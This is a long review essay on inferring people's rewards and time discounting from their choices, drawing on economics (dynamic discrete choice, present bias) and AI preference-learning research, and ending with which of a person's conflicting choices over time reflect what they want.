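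The theory does not cover people who maximise their average reward, the closest match in this framework to rate maximisation, because averaging does not correspond to any discount function. Skalse and Abate note an exception when every episode has the same length. Maximising the average is then the same as maximising the total, which gives every step equal weight. A 210-second session of the yen task fits this description, provided that the state includes the time left. An animal that forages indefinitely does not, so these theorems do not directly answer the question for that case.

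### The same problem in economics

Economists study repeated choices with dynamic discrete choice models, in which each action brings utility now and affects which options the person will have later. They infer the utilities, which serve as the reward function, to predict how people would respond to something new, such as a change in car taxes.

In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choices alone do not reveal the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) prove a version for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which has two factors, β and δ. They assume that people correctly anticipate their own future present bias. Even if the researcher sets the utility of one action to zero in every state, each possible pair of β and δ has exactly one set of utilities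 that reproduces the observed choices.

The proof works backwards from the last period, when there is no future to consider and the choice probabilities directly give the utilities. These utilities give the value of reaching each state in the last period. One period earlier, the probabilities give the sum of an action's utility and its discounted effect on the future. The researcher assumes a discount factor, subtracts the future part and treats the remainder as the action's utility.

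For example, suppose a student can study tonight or rest, and resting has a utility of zero. Studying makes tomorrow better by 10, and the student studies on 27% of nights. With θ at 1, this rate implies that studying is worth 1 less than resting overall. If the student gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9, studying itself must have a utility of −10. With a weight of 0.5 it would be −6, and with 0.1 it would be −2. The same rate therefore fits a student who hates studying but cares about tomorrow and one who barely minds studying but cares little about tomorrow.

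The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains the problem by counting unknowns. With 100 states and two actions, the data supply 100 independent choice probabilities, but there are 200 unknown rewards. Fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state leaves 100 unknown rewards. Determining these takes all 100 probabilities, so the data cannot also determine the discount factor.

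Anchors can also be wrong, even when the model fits the behaviour well. The survey points out that a researcher can always set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. A gym member who exercises 27% of the time would get −1.31 for exercising and −0.31 for going home. These rewards reproduce the behaviour perfectly without revealing anything about the person's aims.

Most of this work also assumes that people know the true probabilities of what will follow from their actions, an assumption economists call rational expectations. This rules out another explanation of choices that look impatient. A member who goes home may want to be fit and be perfectly patient, but doubt that exercise will work.

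### Two situations that differ only in the future

To find the discount factor, economists look for two situations in which an action feels the same now but has different consequences later. They call the assumption that its immediate utility is the same in both an exclusion restriction. Say the student takes another course in which studying is just as unpleasant but makes tomorrow better by 12 instead of 10. If the student studies for that course half the nights, the advantage of studying over resting has risen from −1 to 0. An extra 2 tomorrow is therefore worth an extra 1 today, so the discount factor is 0.5 and the immediate utility of studying is −6.

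Abbring and colleagues apply this idea to shoppers buying margarine. The price of a rival brand shouldn't affect how much someone enjoys the brand they are buying. But if buying a brand makes a person loyal to it, a far-sighted shopper can use the rival's price to help judge the cost of getting locked in. They divide prices and loyalty into 120 states and find 3,400 pairs of states that could supply a restriction.

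An earlier analysis of the same purchases, by Daljord and other colleagues, assumed exponential discounting and estimated a discount factor of 0.41 per week. If that estimate were literally true, shoppers would value a reward a week away at only 41% of what it would be worth to them now. It seems more likely that many of them don't think about future loyalty when they buy margarine, and that this shows up in the estimate as impatience. An exclusion restriction can make it possible to estimate precisely how much people respond to the future, but a weak response may have a cause other than discounting.

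The survey lists other ways to get more information, such as observing the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can reveal the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each environment. Bixter and Luhmann's short and long pauses were two such environments, but different people experienced each one. Researchers can also make some predictions without knowing which reward function is right, because every reward function that fits the data implies the same response to certain changes. The discount factor matters less if they need only those predictions.

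### Why present bias is hard to measure

With present bias, the researcher has two discount factors to find and so needs at least two restrictions. Abbring and colleagues show that β and δ are then usually identified, meaning that only a finite number of pairs fit. With an infinite horizon and two restrictions, the upper limit on that number is the square of the number of states, which would be 14,400 for the margarine data. More restrictions should reduce the number of pairs that fit.

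In the paper's three-period example, a person in the second period gives the one remaining period a weight of βδ. Choices in that period can therefore reveal the product but not β and δ separately. To separate them, the researcher has to see how someone in the first period weighs the third period against the second.

That comparison provides little information. A β of 0.90 with a δ of 0.95 gives tomorrow a weight of 0.855, and so does a β of 0.95 with a δ of 0.90. The two pairs first differ on the day after tomorrow, which gets a weight of 0.81 with the first pair and 0.77 with the second. The researcher has to detect this small difference in choices that also reflect random variation and many unknown utilities. Abbring and colleagues therefore conclude that data can give a precise estimate of βδ but imprecise estimates of β and δ. The released paper omits the margarine estimates with present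 bias because the data are proprietary, so readers can't check how imprecise those estimates were.

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gets a stronger result by also assuming that there is a final period and that the utility of each action in each state never changes. People are again assumed to be sophisticated. As the end approaches, fewer periods remain while the immediate utilities stay the same, so changes in behaviour reveal how people weigh the future. The end of a block in Bixter and Luhmann's task is informative for the same reason. If there are J states, the researcher needs J − 1 pairs of situations with equal utility and at least 3J − 1 periods of data. Under some further technical conditions, exactly one β and one δ then fit the data.

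The data requirements grow quickly. Five states need 14 periods, while 120 states, as in the margarine study, would need 359. And a unique answer can still be hard to estimate. Tsubota simulated people with five states and 16 periods, and estimated β, δ and two utility parameters from their choices:

| True β | People per sample | Average estimate of β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
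| 0.85 | 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.70 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

Even with 160,000 choices, a researcher usually couldn't tell a β of 0.85 from no present bias. The utility parameters were far more precise, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less. Tsubota considers the estimator's performance good, and its estimates are close to correct on average, but an estimate of β from a single data set can be far off. The pooled estimates of β for money were 0.94 and 0.98. Distinguishing 0.94 from 1 would take a standard error of about 0.03, which means more than 40 times as many people as in the simulation if the error shrinks with the square root of the sample. The simulation drew the consequences of each action at random, so an experiment designed to bring out present bias should need far fewer people.

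Naivety is even harder to identify, because a naive person is wrong about their own future choices and the data don't record what they expected. In the gym example, a sophisticated person who enjoyed joining, with a reward of 1 instead of −1, would behave exactly like the naive person. Tsubota argues that, for this reason, naivety cannot be identified. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed otherwise in a 2015 study of mammogram decisions, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that their proof was wrong. However, Abbring and colleagues credit Mahajan and colleagues, who studied demand for insecticide-treated bed nets, with identifying partial naivety in a three-period model under particular restrictions.

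Abbring and colleagues suggest building studies around preference reversals instead. A person who pays to limit their own future options, for example by locking up savings, shows that they expect to change their mind. The same approach would work at the gym, where even unlimited data on the original choices can't distinguish a person with the true rewards from one with the alternative rewards, under which fitness is worth nothing. Suppose the person outside is offered a membership that commits them to exercising. With the true rewards, the sophisticated person values this at 1 and accepts 73% of the time. With the alternative rewards, it is worth −1.5 and they accept 18% of the time.

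### When the learner knows nothing about how people plan

All these results assume that the person follows one of a few known rules. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's discounting, biases and mistakes. In their setup, the learner knows what the person would do in every situation and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from this.

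Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the learner can always choose a planner that ignores rewards and lists what the person does. Acting on a reward function chosen this way could have very bad results. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

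The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. But some absurd explanations turn out to be very simple. For the naive person at the gym, they include these:

- The person wants nothing and joins and goes home automatically.
- The person wants exactly what they do, so joining and then going home is a complete success.
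- The person hates every action they take and always picks the worst one available.

A program for any of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Every explanation has to contain at least that much information, so none can be much simpler. Suppose we also take a sensible account of the person's wants and biases, change the sign of every reward, and make the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The learner therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether the person wants to be fit or dreads it.

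Armstrong and Mindermann's full argument requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones. They offer this as a conjecture and give mostly informal reasons for it. A full account of someone's irrationality would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to capture that an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. The sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the sensible explanation.

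A program's length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, and the result would be false for that language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This limit seems fair, because anyone who designed a language to favour the correct explanation would already have to know that explanation.

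Another objection is that the same argument would show that physicists can't discover laws, a conclusion nobody accepts. The motion of the planets also splits into two parts, the laws of physics and the planets' starting positions, and it can be split in absurd ways too. A program could use the laws to calculate every position and then present the result as a bare list, and it would be hardly longer than the sensible program. But physicists mainly need the laws for prediction, and the list gives the same predictions. A system meant to help someone needs more than correct predictions, because two explanations can predict all the same behaviour but have different implications for whether to encourage the person to exercise.

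Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answers are behaviour too. A learner can use the answers as evidence of what people want only if it assumes that they usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake and no observation can establish them. People often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, so they must share many of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions will suffice, given enough data.

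Exclusion restrictions serve a similar purpose, and some are much easier to accept than others. Few people would dispute that the price of one margarine doesn't change the taste of another. Assuming that someone who goes home from the gym really wants to be fit is far more contentious, but a learner needs some assumption like that to attribute the choice to impatience.

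## Which methods infer how a person treats delay instead of assuming it?

A learner can list several ways a person might plan and treat delay, give each a starting probability, and update those probabilities from the person's choices. The list and the starting probabilities are still assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but a researcher can vary them and see how much the answer changes. The best-known methods date from 2016 to 2022, and researchers have tested them almost entirely on simulated people.

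### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled someone walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Walkers can differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount (h), how randomly they choose (θ), and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be very pleasant at first but worth little afterwards.

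The walkers who discount plan by a recursion. Let d be the number of steps ahead that a walker is imagining. The value of taking action a in state s is then

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a)/(1 + hd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the walker expects to take there, and E averages over both. When actually choosing, the walker applies the softmax rule to these values with d = 0. A naive walker predicts a′ using d + 1, as if they will still see things from today's distance when they get there. A sophisticated walker predicts a′ using 0, which is the distance they will really have. The two types differ in nothing else.

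Here is an example with invented numbers. A walker with an h of 1 per step values donuts at 10 and a vegetarian cafe at 24. The nearest donut shop is five steps away. The short route to the cafe takes ten steps, and after the sixth the walker is one step from a second donut shop. A twelve-step route avoids that shop.

| Destination | Value at the start | Value after six steps of the short route |
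|---|---|---|
| Nearest donut shop | 1.67 | – |
| Second donut shop | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 2.18 | 4.80 |
| Cafe by the long route | 1.85 | – |

The naive walker sets off for the cafe by the short route and ends up eating donuts. The sophisticated walker foresees this and takes the long route. With these distances and this h, the naive walk happens only if the cafe is worth between 18.3 and 25. So a learner that correctly models the walker as naive can infer quite precisely how much they like the cafe, even though they never reached it.

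For each possible walker, the learner multiplies the prior probability by the probability that such a walker would take the observed steps. Evans and colleagues used uniform priors and a grid of possible values, so they could do this calculation for every combination.

In the paper's main example, a walker eats donuts on two days out of three and takes a long route to the vegetarian cafe on the other. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A model without changing preferences infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as a random error. If the model started from even odds, as uniform priors suggest, the three walks moved the odds only to about 1.4 to 1. The 0.59 probability also depends on the priors, and it rises if they make very random behaviour less likely.

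Evans and colleagues then showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the walker preferred the cafe. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50. The interval should be about twice as wide, so the result is compatible with an even split.

Even a clear majority would have shown only that the model's explanations of behaviour match people's. The walker was a drawing, with no true preference to check against, so the judges and the model could both be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. In another of their experiments, judges who didn't know what the walker believed attributed the naive walk to a false belief or a liking for the second shop more often than to temptation, and the model also ranked temptation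 lower.

This framework could represent someone who values time by what they could earn in it, but the published version does not. Each walk ends at a restaurant, so arriving early has no benefit. Someone who picks the nearest donut shop because they have to get back to work would therefore look impatient or fond of donuts. A researcher could fix this by adding a clock and later trials to each state. A walker who doesn't discount would then try to get as much as possible in the time available. A session of the yen task has 140 steps, with at most 3 steps left for white and 10 for yellow. That makes about 4,200 states, so a computer could easily solve the problem exactly.

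### Watching for the moment when someone switches

In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Matthias Schultheis, Constantin Rothkopf and Heinz Koeppl (2022) reverse the usual problem by assuming that the learner knows the rewards and has to infer the discount function. Their data are the moments when a person switches from one action to another. The two actions must be equally valuable at that moment, so each switch works like a point on an indifference line.

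As in Sozou's account, they treat the discount function as a chance of survival, here the chance that the task is still going after t seconds:

S(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a

The risk that it ends in the next instant is then a/(b + t) per second. For any a and b, the value V of the person's position must satisfy a balance at every moment:

risk × V = the highest available (reward per second + expected change in V per second)

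A neural network learns values that satisfy this equation at randomly chosen positions and times. A second network estimates how V would change if a or b changed. The method uses these estimates to adjust a and b until the two actions are as close to equal in value as possible at every observed switch.

The time at which a person switches between two rewards can reveal how steeply they discount, but a small error about the rewards' values can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a is 1, which gives the ordinary hyperbola with steepness h = 1/b. An experimenter keeps asking someone whether they would set out for a reward two seconds away or one worth twice as much nine seconds away. As time passes safely, the person's estimate of the risk falls, and they switch to the larger reward after 5 − 1/h seconds. A switch at three seconds therefore means that h is 0.5. But if the larger reward is really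 worth 2.17 times as much to them, the same switch means that h is 1. Underestimating the larger reward by 8% therefore makes the inferred steepness half its true value.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a person with a steady income either spends it or saves it in an account with a fluctuating interest rate. In the other, a person moves along a line towards a small reward nearby or a larger one further away, and incurs a small penalty for moving. The researchers generated switching times from known values of a and b, added noise, and calculated the mismatch for a grid of possible values. The mismatch was low near the true values, and the calculated adjustments mostly pointed towards them, so the method can work when its assumptions hold. The researchers had not yet tried it on people.

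The simulated people also differ from the donut eater, who abandons a plan because a temptation has come close. They switch from spending to investing as the risk seems to fall. The paper calls this a preference reversal, but they could have planned the switch from the start. A learner that modelled only people like them could not explain the donut eater's behaviour.

The general equation could handle a session of fixed length if the chance that the task is still going stayed near one until the end and then dropped steeply. The curve used in the tests can't take that shape, so a learner using it could mistake a person's response to the time limit for hyperbolic discounting.

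*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) improves the planning half of the problem with a method for artificial agents that have general discount functions. It credits Schultheis and colleagues with noticing that such agents need policies that change with time, which the agent built by Fedus and colleagues lacked. The new method learned faster and earned more reward than that agent. It doesn't infer anything from behaviour, but any learner that considers many discount functions needs to plan well with each one.

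### Biases that reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that some biased people reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational person does, as long as the learner knows what their bias is. In one of their grid worlds, a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 1 or nothing. A far-sighted person always heads for the distant reward, so the learner can't tell from their route what the nearer one is worth. A person who plans only five steps ahead stops at the nearer reward if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth nothing.

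The same effect appeared with a simulated driver that had one of four reward functions. When the driver planned three steps ahead, a learner given this planning horizon assigned the true reward function a probability of about 50% (a geometric average, calculated from the paper's log loss). When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the figure was 25%, no better than guessing. The far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever its reward function. The short-sighted driver left the road to overtake if its reward function put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise.

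In small random environments, every bias the study tried except a distorted perception of gains and losses improved inference at some strength. But the study compared the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that bias usually helps. The evidence is also better for short-sightedness than for hyperbolic discounting, because the study's hyperbolic people never change their minds.

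The benefit is also small compared with the accuracy lost by treating biased people as rational apart from random errors. This is a good reason to infer the bias along with the rewards, as Evans and colleagues do, and to consider several kinds of bias.

### Learning how someone plans from examples

A list of possible biases may leave out the one that explains a person's behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that explains all behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

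Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the whole process by which a person turns rewards into actions. They simulated people in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, all the rewards were unknown. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the behaviour.

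The table shows what share of the maximum reward someone would get by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. "Noisy" people choose by the softmax rule. The method in the last column replaces the neural network with an exact planning calculation, which assumes that people are close to optimal.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes softmax | Network learns, some rewards known | Network learns, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
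|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Noisy naive hyperbolic | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Noisy sophisticated hyperbolic | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the network loses more by planning imprecisely than it gains by learning the bias. They base this mainly on the first row, where the exact planner's assumption is correct. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, probably the most realistic people in the table, the network that knew some rewards did about twice as well as the exact planner. An exact planner that allowed for the noise might have done as well as the network, but they did not test one.

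Most of the improvement for these people came from knowing some of the rewards. Without that knowledge, learning the bias worked about as well as assuming softmax. When no rewards were known and the network did not start as a perfect planner, it achieved only 3% of the maximum, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

Tasks that pay coins or points provide known rewards for studying delay, but the method assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Patt's students showed no link between patience for photographs and patience for hypothetical money, so a planner trained on coins might give wrong answers about other rewards. It would also need far more data than one person can provide. Shah's network had 8,000 complete policies, each giving the person's action in every square, while a volunteer in the yen task pressed a button 700 times.

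A flexible network could learn to value time according to the overall reward rate, but only from examples in which that rate varies. If every example had the same pause, training would not favour this rule over a suitable fixed discount rate.

### Comparing people who want the same things

Yao and colleagues use differences between people to separate what they want from how impatient they are. They assume that several people share one reward function but have different discount factors. Their first method starts with one set of discount factors and looks for a reward function that makes each person's choices best by the widest possible margin. It then repeats the search with other sets and keeps the set that gives the widest margin.

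Suppose two people choose between a small reward after one step and a large one after three, and only one of them waits. If they value the rewards equally, the ratio of the small reward's value to the large one's must lie between the squares of their discount factors. Each further choice narrows the possibilities. In simulated experiments with more than two people, only a small set of discount factors was consistent with any reward function. This finding comes from particular tasks and depends on everyone wanting the same things, so *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* slightly overstates it in saying that such data identify both rewards and discount factors.

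The method also assumes exponential discounting. It would model one person who takes the value of time into account as several people with the same tastes but a different k each. It could fit a k to every situation in its data, but could not predict k for a new one.

### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what the options are like. In the experiment by Seinstra and colleagues, people had to discover the delays by trying each option, so an early choice of the larger reward could have reflected curiosity instead of patience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer in such cases. One of their examples is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres they like.

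How much an observer can infer about a person's values depends on how the person learns. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best but not by how much. Someone who always picks yellow might value it slightly more than white or a hundred times more. The observer can learn more if the person keeps choosing by the softmax rule as their estimates improve, because the frequency of each choice reflects its value. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows at roughly the same rate. A hundred times as many choices would therefore cut the observer's average error to about a tenth.

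Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out discounting, so their method can't measure impatience. They model people as trying to maximise their total reward over a fixed number of steps, which is what a person in a fixed-time task should do if every second of waiting counts as a step. The results are mathematical, and the researchers have not tested them on people.

Recommender systems raise a related problem because they often have to infer preferences from how long people watch. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user's rational side decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive side decides how long to continue, so long viewing isn't evidence that the user values the content. The model gives all users the same discount factor, although its analysis can allow for differences. It also treats session length as purely impulsive, so someone who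 watches longer because they have a free evening would seem to have less self-control. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes work by Anwar and Hardt that also separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests.

### What a model with a price on time would need

A learner with the right discount function can still misinterpret choices about delay if its description of the task stops too early. In the ten-minute coin task, a person chooses between one coin after three seconds and two coins after ten, with a two-second pause after either. Suppose the person discounts by only 1% per second and we treat the task as if it went on indefinitely.

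| What the learner's model includes | Value of one coin after 3 s | Value of two coins after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Only the next reward | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| The next reward and all later trials | 19.8 | 15.9 |

This person takes the single coin because it lets them start the next trial sooner. A learner that considers only the next reward predicts that they will wait for two coins. To explain their choice while keeping the 1% discount rate, it must infer that one coin is worth at least 93% as much to them as two. Including the later trials corrects this mistake without a new theory of discounting.

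When the delays vary from trial to trial, it may be simpler to put the price of time directly into the choice rule. Let v_S and v_L be the values of the two rewards to the person. One possible model, which combines softmax with the best policy for the yen task, is

P(larger-later) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ[(v_L − v_S) − (u + cρ)(D_L − D_S)]))

Here u is how much the person dislikes each second of waiting, and c is how far they misjudge what a second could earn, where c = 1 means they judge it correctly. For each possible pair of u and c, the learner calculates ρ, the highest reward rate that the delays and pauses allow, rather than fitting it to the data. The model can therefore predict what the person will do when the pause changes.

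Choices in a single session can't separate these quantities, because the longest extra wait a person accepts depends only on the ratio (v_L − v_S)/(u + cρ). The next table shows three people who would all wait up to 5.3 extra seconds in a version of the yen task that replaces the coins with small and large prizes of unknown value and keeps the original delays without rounding.

| Person | Longest extra wait, 1.5 s pause | Longest extra wait, 4 s pause | Longest extra wait, last trial of a session | Three small prizes or one large, same delay |
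|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices time 31% too high; large prize worth 4 small ones | 5.3 s | 7.3 s | No limit | One large |
| Prices time correctly; large prize worth 2.75 small ones | 5.3 s | 7.7 s | No limit | Three small |
| Dislikes waiting by a fixed amount; large prize worth 4 small ones | 5.3 s | 5.3 s | 5.3 s | One large |

Changing the pause distinguishes the third person from the other two, but it barely separates the first from the second, who would choose differently on only about one trial in 25. To tell those two apart, the learner needs choices in which both options take equally long, so that only the values of the prizes matter. This assumes that three small prizes are worth three times as much as one.

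The last trial of a session, like the end of Bixter and Luhmann's blocks, helps to separate a dislike of waiting from a concern for lost earnings. Sessions of different lengths would provide more such trials and would show whether people respond to the time remaining or just become tired. The same people should take part in every condition, so that researchers can see how each person adjusts.

Outside the laboratory, the learner also has to infer what a person would do with the time they save. The survey describes a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million trips from Google Maps. Such a model could include a penalty for each minute of travel. But a single penalty per minute would not fit the lawyer who buys a quick sandwich on weekdays and queues for lunch at weekends. To predict both choices, the learner would need data on when the lawyer is working and roughly what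 an hour of that work pays.

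## When a person's choices conflict over time, which ones show what the person wants?

Suppose a learner has a complete and accurate model of the naive person at the gym, and can predict that they will join and then go home. The model still doesn't determine whether the learner should encourage them to stay. Joining and exercising was worth 1 to them beforehand, but exercising is worth −1 once they are a member. Both values are correct, and a discount function doesn't determine which one to act on.

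### The plan made from a distance

Most economists who study present bias take the person's earlier plan as showing what they want. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would now want their future behaviour to be. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, this amounts to setting β to 1 and keeping δ. This is appealing because on Sunday neither Tuesday nor Wednesday is the present, so the person compares the two days without giving either extra weight.

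Their main example is a task that someone must do exactly once before a deadline. Suppose a report takes 10 units of effort today and 5% more for each day the person puts it off, and β is 0.9. Doing it tomorrow takes 10.5 units, which feel like 9.45 today, so a naive person waits, expecting to do it tomorrow. They repeat this every day until the deadline two weeks later, when the report takes 19.8 units. Even with the bias, the person on the first day would rather spend 10 units immediately than 19.8 later, and on every later day they would rather have finished already. The long-run perspective and the person's preferences on each day therefore all favour doing the report on the first day over doing it at the deadline. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, observe that the long-run perspective often agrees with a test that takes every moment's preferences into account, and they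 expect the long-run perspective to prove the best single standard.

In the gym example, the person's choices at the two moments do conflict, and it matters how far ahead the "long-run" choice is made. Nine years before the first payment, a hyperbolic discounter with a discount rate h of 0.2 per day prefers 100 dollars to 110 dollars a year later. Eleven years before it, the same person prefers the 110 dollars. An assistant therefore has no single long-run plan to follow, because the person's preference depends on how far ahead they are asked.

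O'Donoghue and Rabin can reply that a hyperbola is the wrong model. They think nearly all the inconsistency comes from giving extra weight to what is available now. If so, a person choosing in advance would prefer the same option however far ahead they chose. Augenblick's finding that a delay of a few hours removed much of the bias supports this view.

### Only the choices that agree

Someone could equally argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and that their plans are too cerebral. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, think choices alone can't settle which view is right, so they don't take a side. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person picks one in advance and the other on the day, neither counts as better.

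We could explain the conflict away by treating "a burger I choose on Tuesday" and "a burger I choose on Sunday" as different goods, so that someone who wants only one of them is consistent. But when an adviser makes the decision, the good becomes "a burger my adviser chooses", which the person has never accepted or refused. Their past choices would then give the adviser no guidance. The same applies to an AI assistant that orders the food.

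This standard does not rank exercising at the gym against going home, but it can still support some advice. Nobody outside the gym would knowingly pay for a membership and not use it, and the naive person does so only because they mispredict their own behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road don't reveal a wish to be run over. An assistant could therefore warn the person before they pay, without deciding whether they ought to exercise.

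The difficulty is that the standard rarely settles which option is better. Take someone with a β of 0.95 and no other discounting, who can have 100 units of enjoyment in 30 days or a larger amount in 31. The later reward is clearly better by Bernheim and Rangel's formula only if it exceeds about 466 units. The formula takes 5% off the later reward for each of the 31 days, but only 5% in total off the earlier one, because a long series of daily decisions, each slightly favouring the present, could lead the person to the smaller reward. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when the periods are short, their standard may help with procrastination but not with retirement.

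They suggest ignoring decisions that people make in stages and keeping those in which they settle everything at once. For ordinary saving and spending, the best plan is then whatever the person would choose at the beginning, which is close to the long-run perspective. This approach favours the early choice because the first moment is the only one without a past in the model, and so the only one whose preferences choices can fully reveal. A person on Tuesday may care about how Monday went, but no choice can reveal this because nobody can choose the past. This is a limit of the evidence and doesn't show that people are wiser when they plan.

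### The person who is choosing now

Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, object to the search for a person's true preference. Suppose an office worker orders an apple for next week but wants a chocolate bar when it arrives. An economist who diagnoses present bias will favour the apple. Another might favour the chocolate bar, on the grounds that the worker ordered while full and failed to imagine being hungry, an error called projection bias. It is very hard to tell from behaviour which diagnosis is correct, so an adviser can justify either snack by choosing the diagnosis that supports it. Krügel and Uhl would treat the worker as several selves who manage a conflict between them, and they want outsiders not to intervene until someone has shown a need for it.

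But those selves don't have equal power. A 20-year-old smoker can leave their 60-year-old self with a disease, and the older self can't bargain with the younger. In *Internalities and Paternalism*, Rasmusen (2012) weighs the selves against each other, as a cost-benefit analysis weighs different people. On this view, banning a vice can be justified if the vice takes away more happiness later than it adds now and the person can't borrow as much as they would like. Krügel and Uhl answer that people already manage such conflicts and that outsiders rarely know enough to do it for them.

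This is a good argument against a ban, but it is less useful to an assistant that has to order something. If the assistant follows the most recent instruction, it sides with the later self. Counting every self equally has odd results too. In the usual version, each self cares only about the present and the future. Bernheim and Rangel point out that saving everything for the last day of life then always passes the test, even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan would take something from that day's self.

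### What the person thinks on reflection

Another approach is to ask which of the two choices the person endorses on reflection. Evans and colleagues use this idea when they describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. Unlike the long-run perspective, this approach doesn't always favour the plan. Someone might decide that their plans are too strict and be glad whenever they give in.

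Bernheim and Rangel raise an objection that applies here. If a person decides in advance whether to follow their plan or their later impulse, we can't use that decision to tell whether people judge well in advance. Asking the person to evaluate the decision only repeats the problem. Regret isn't neutral either, since it often comes when the pleasure is over and only the bad consequences remain.

The best reply is to ask at several times. If the smoker wants to quit before lighting up, while smoking and the next morning, the judgement doesn't depend on when we ask. If the answers change, reflection hasn't resolved the conflict, and an assistant shouldn't pretend that it has. Either way, treating the answers as authoritative is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though many people would accept it about themselves.

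### One lunch, two explanations

This matters only if the choices really conflict. On Sunday, the lawyer who sometimes buys a quick sandwich tells an assistant to order a cooked lunch for Tuesday. At noon on Tuesday, the lawyer asks for a sandwich instead. Suppose the sandwich is worth 16 and is ready immediately, while the cooked lunch is worth 24 and takes 25 minutes longer. A minute of work is normally worth 0.2, but it is worth 0.5 on a day when a court filing is due.

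| Situation | Sandwich | Cooked lunch, minus lost work | Lawyer's choice | Effect of enforcing Sunday's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, planning for a normal day | 16 | 19 | Cooked lunch | – |
| Tuesday, normal day, β = 0.75 | 16 | 14.25 | Sandwich | Gains 3 |
| Tuesday, filing due, no present bias | 16 | 11.5 | Sandwich | Loses 4.5 |

(The gains and losses leave out β, as the long-run perspective requires.)

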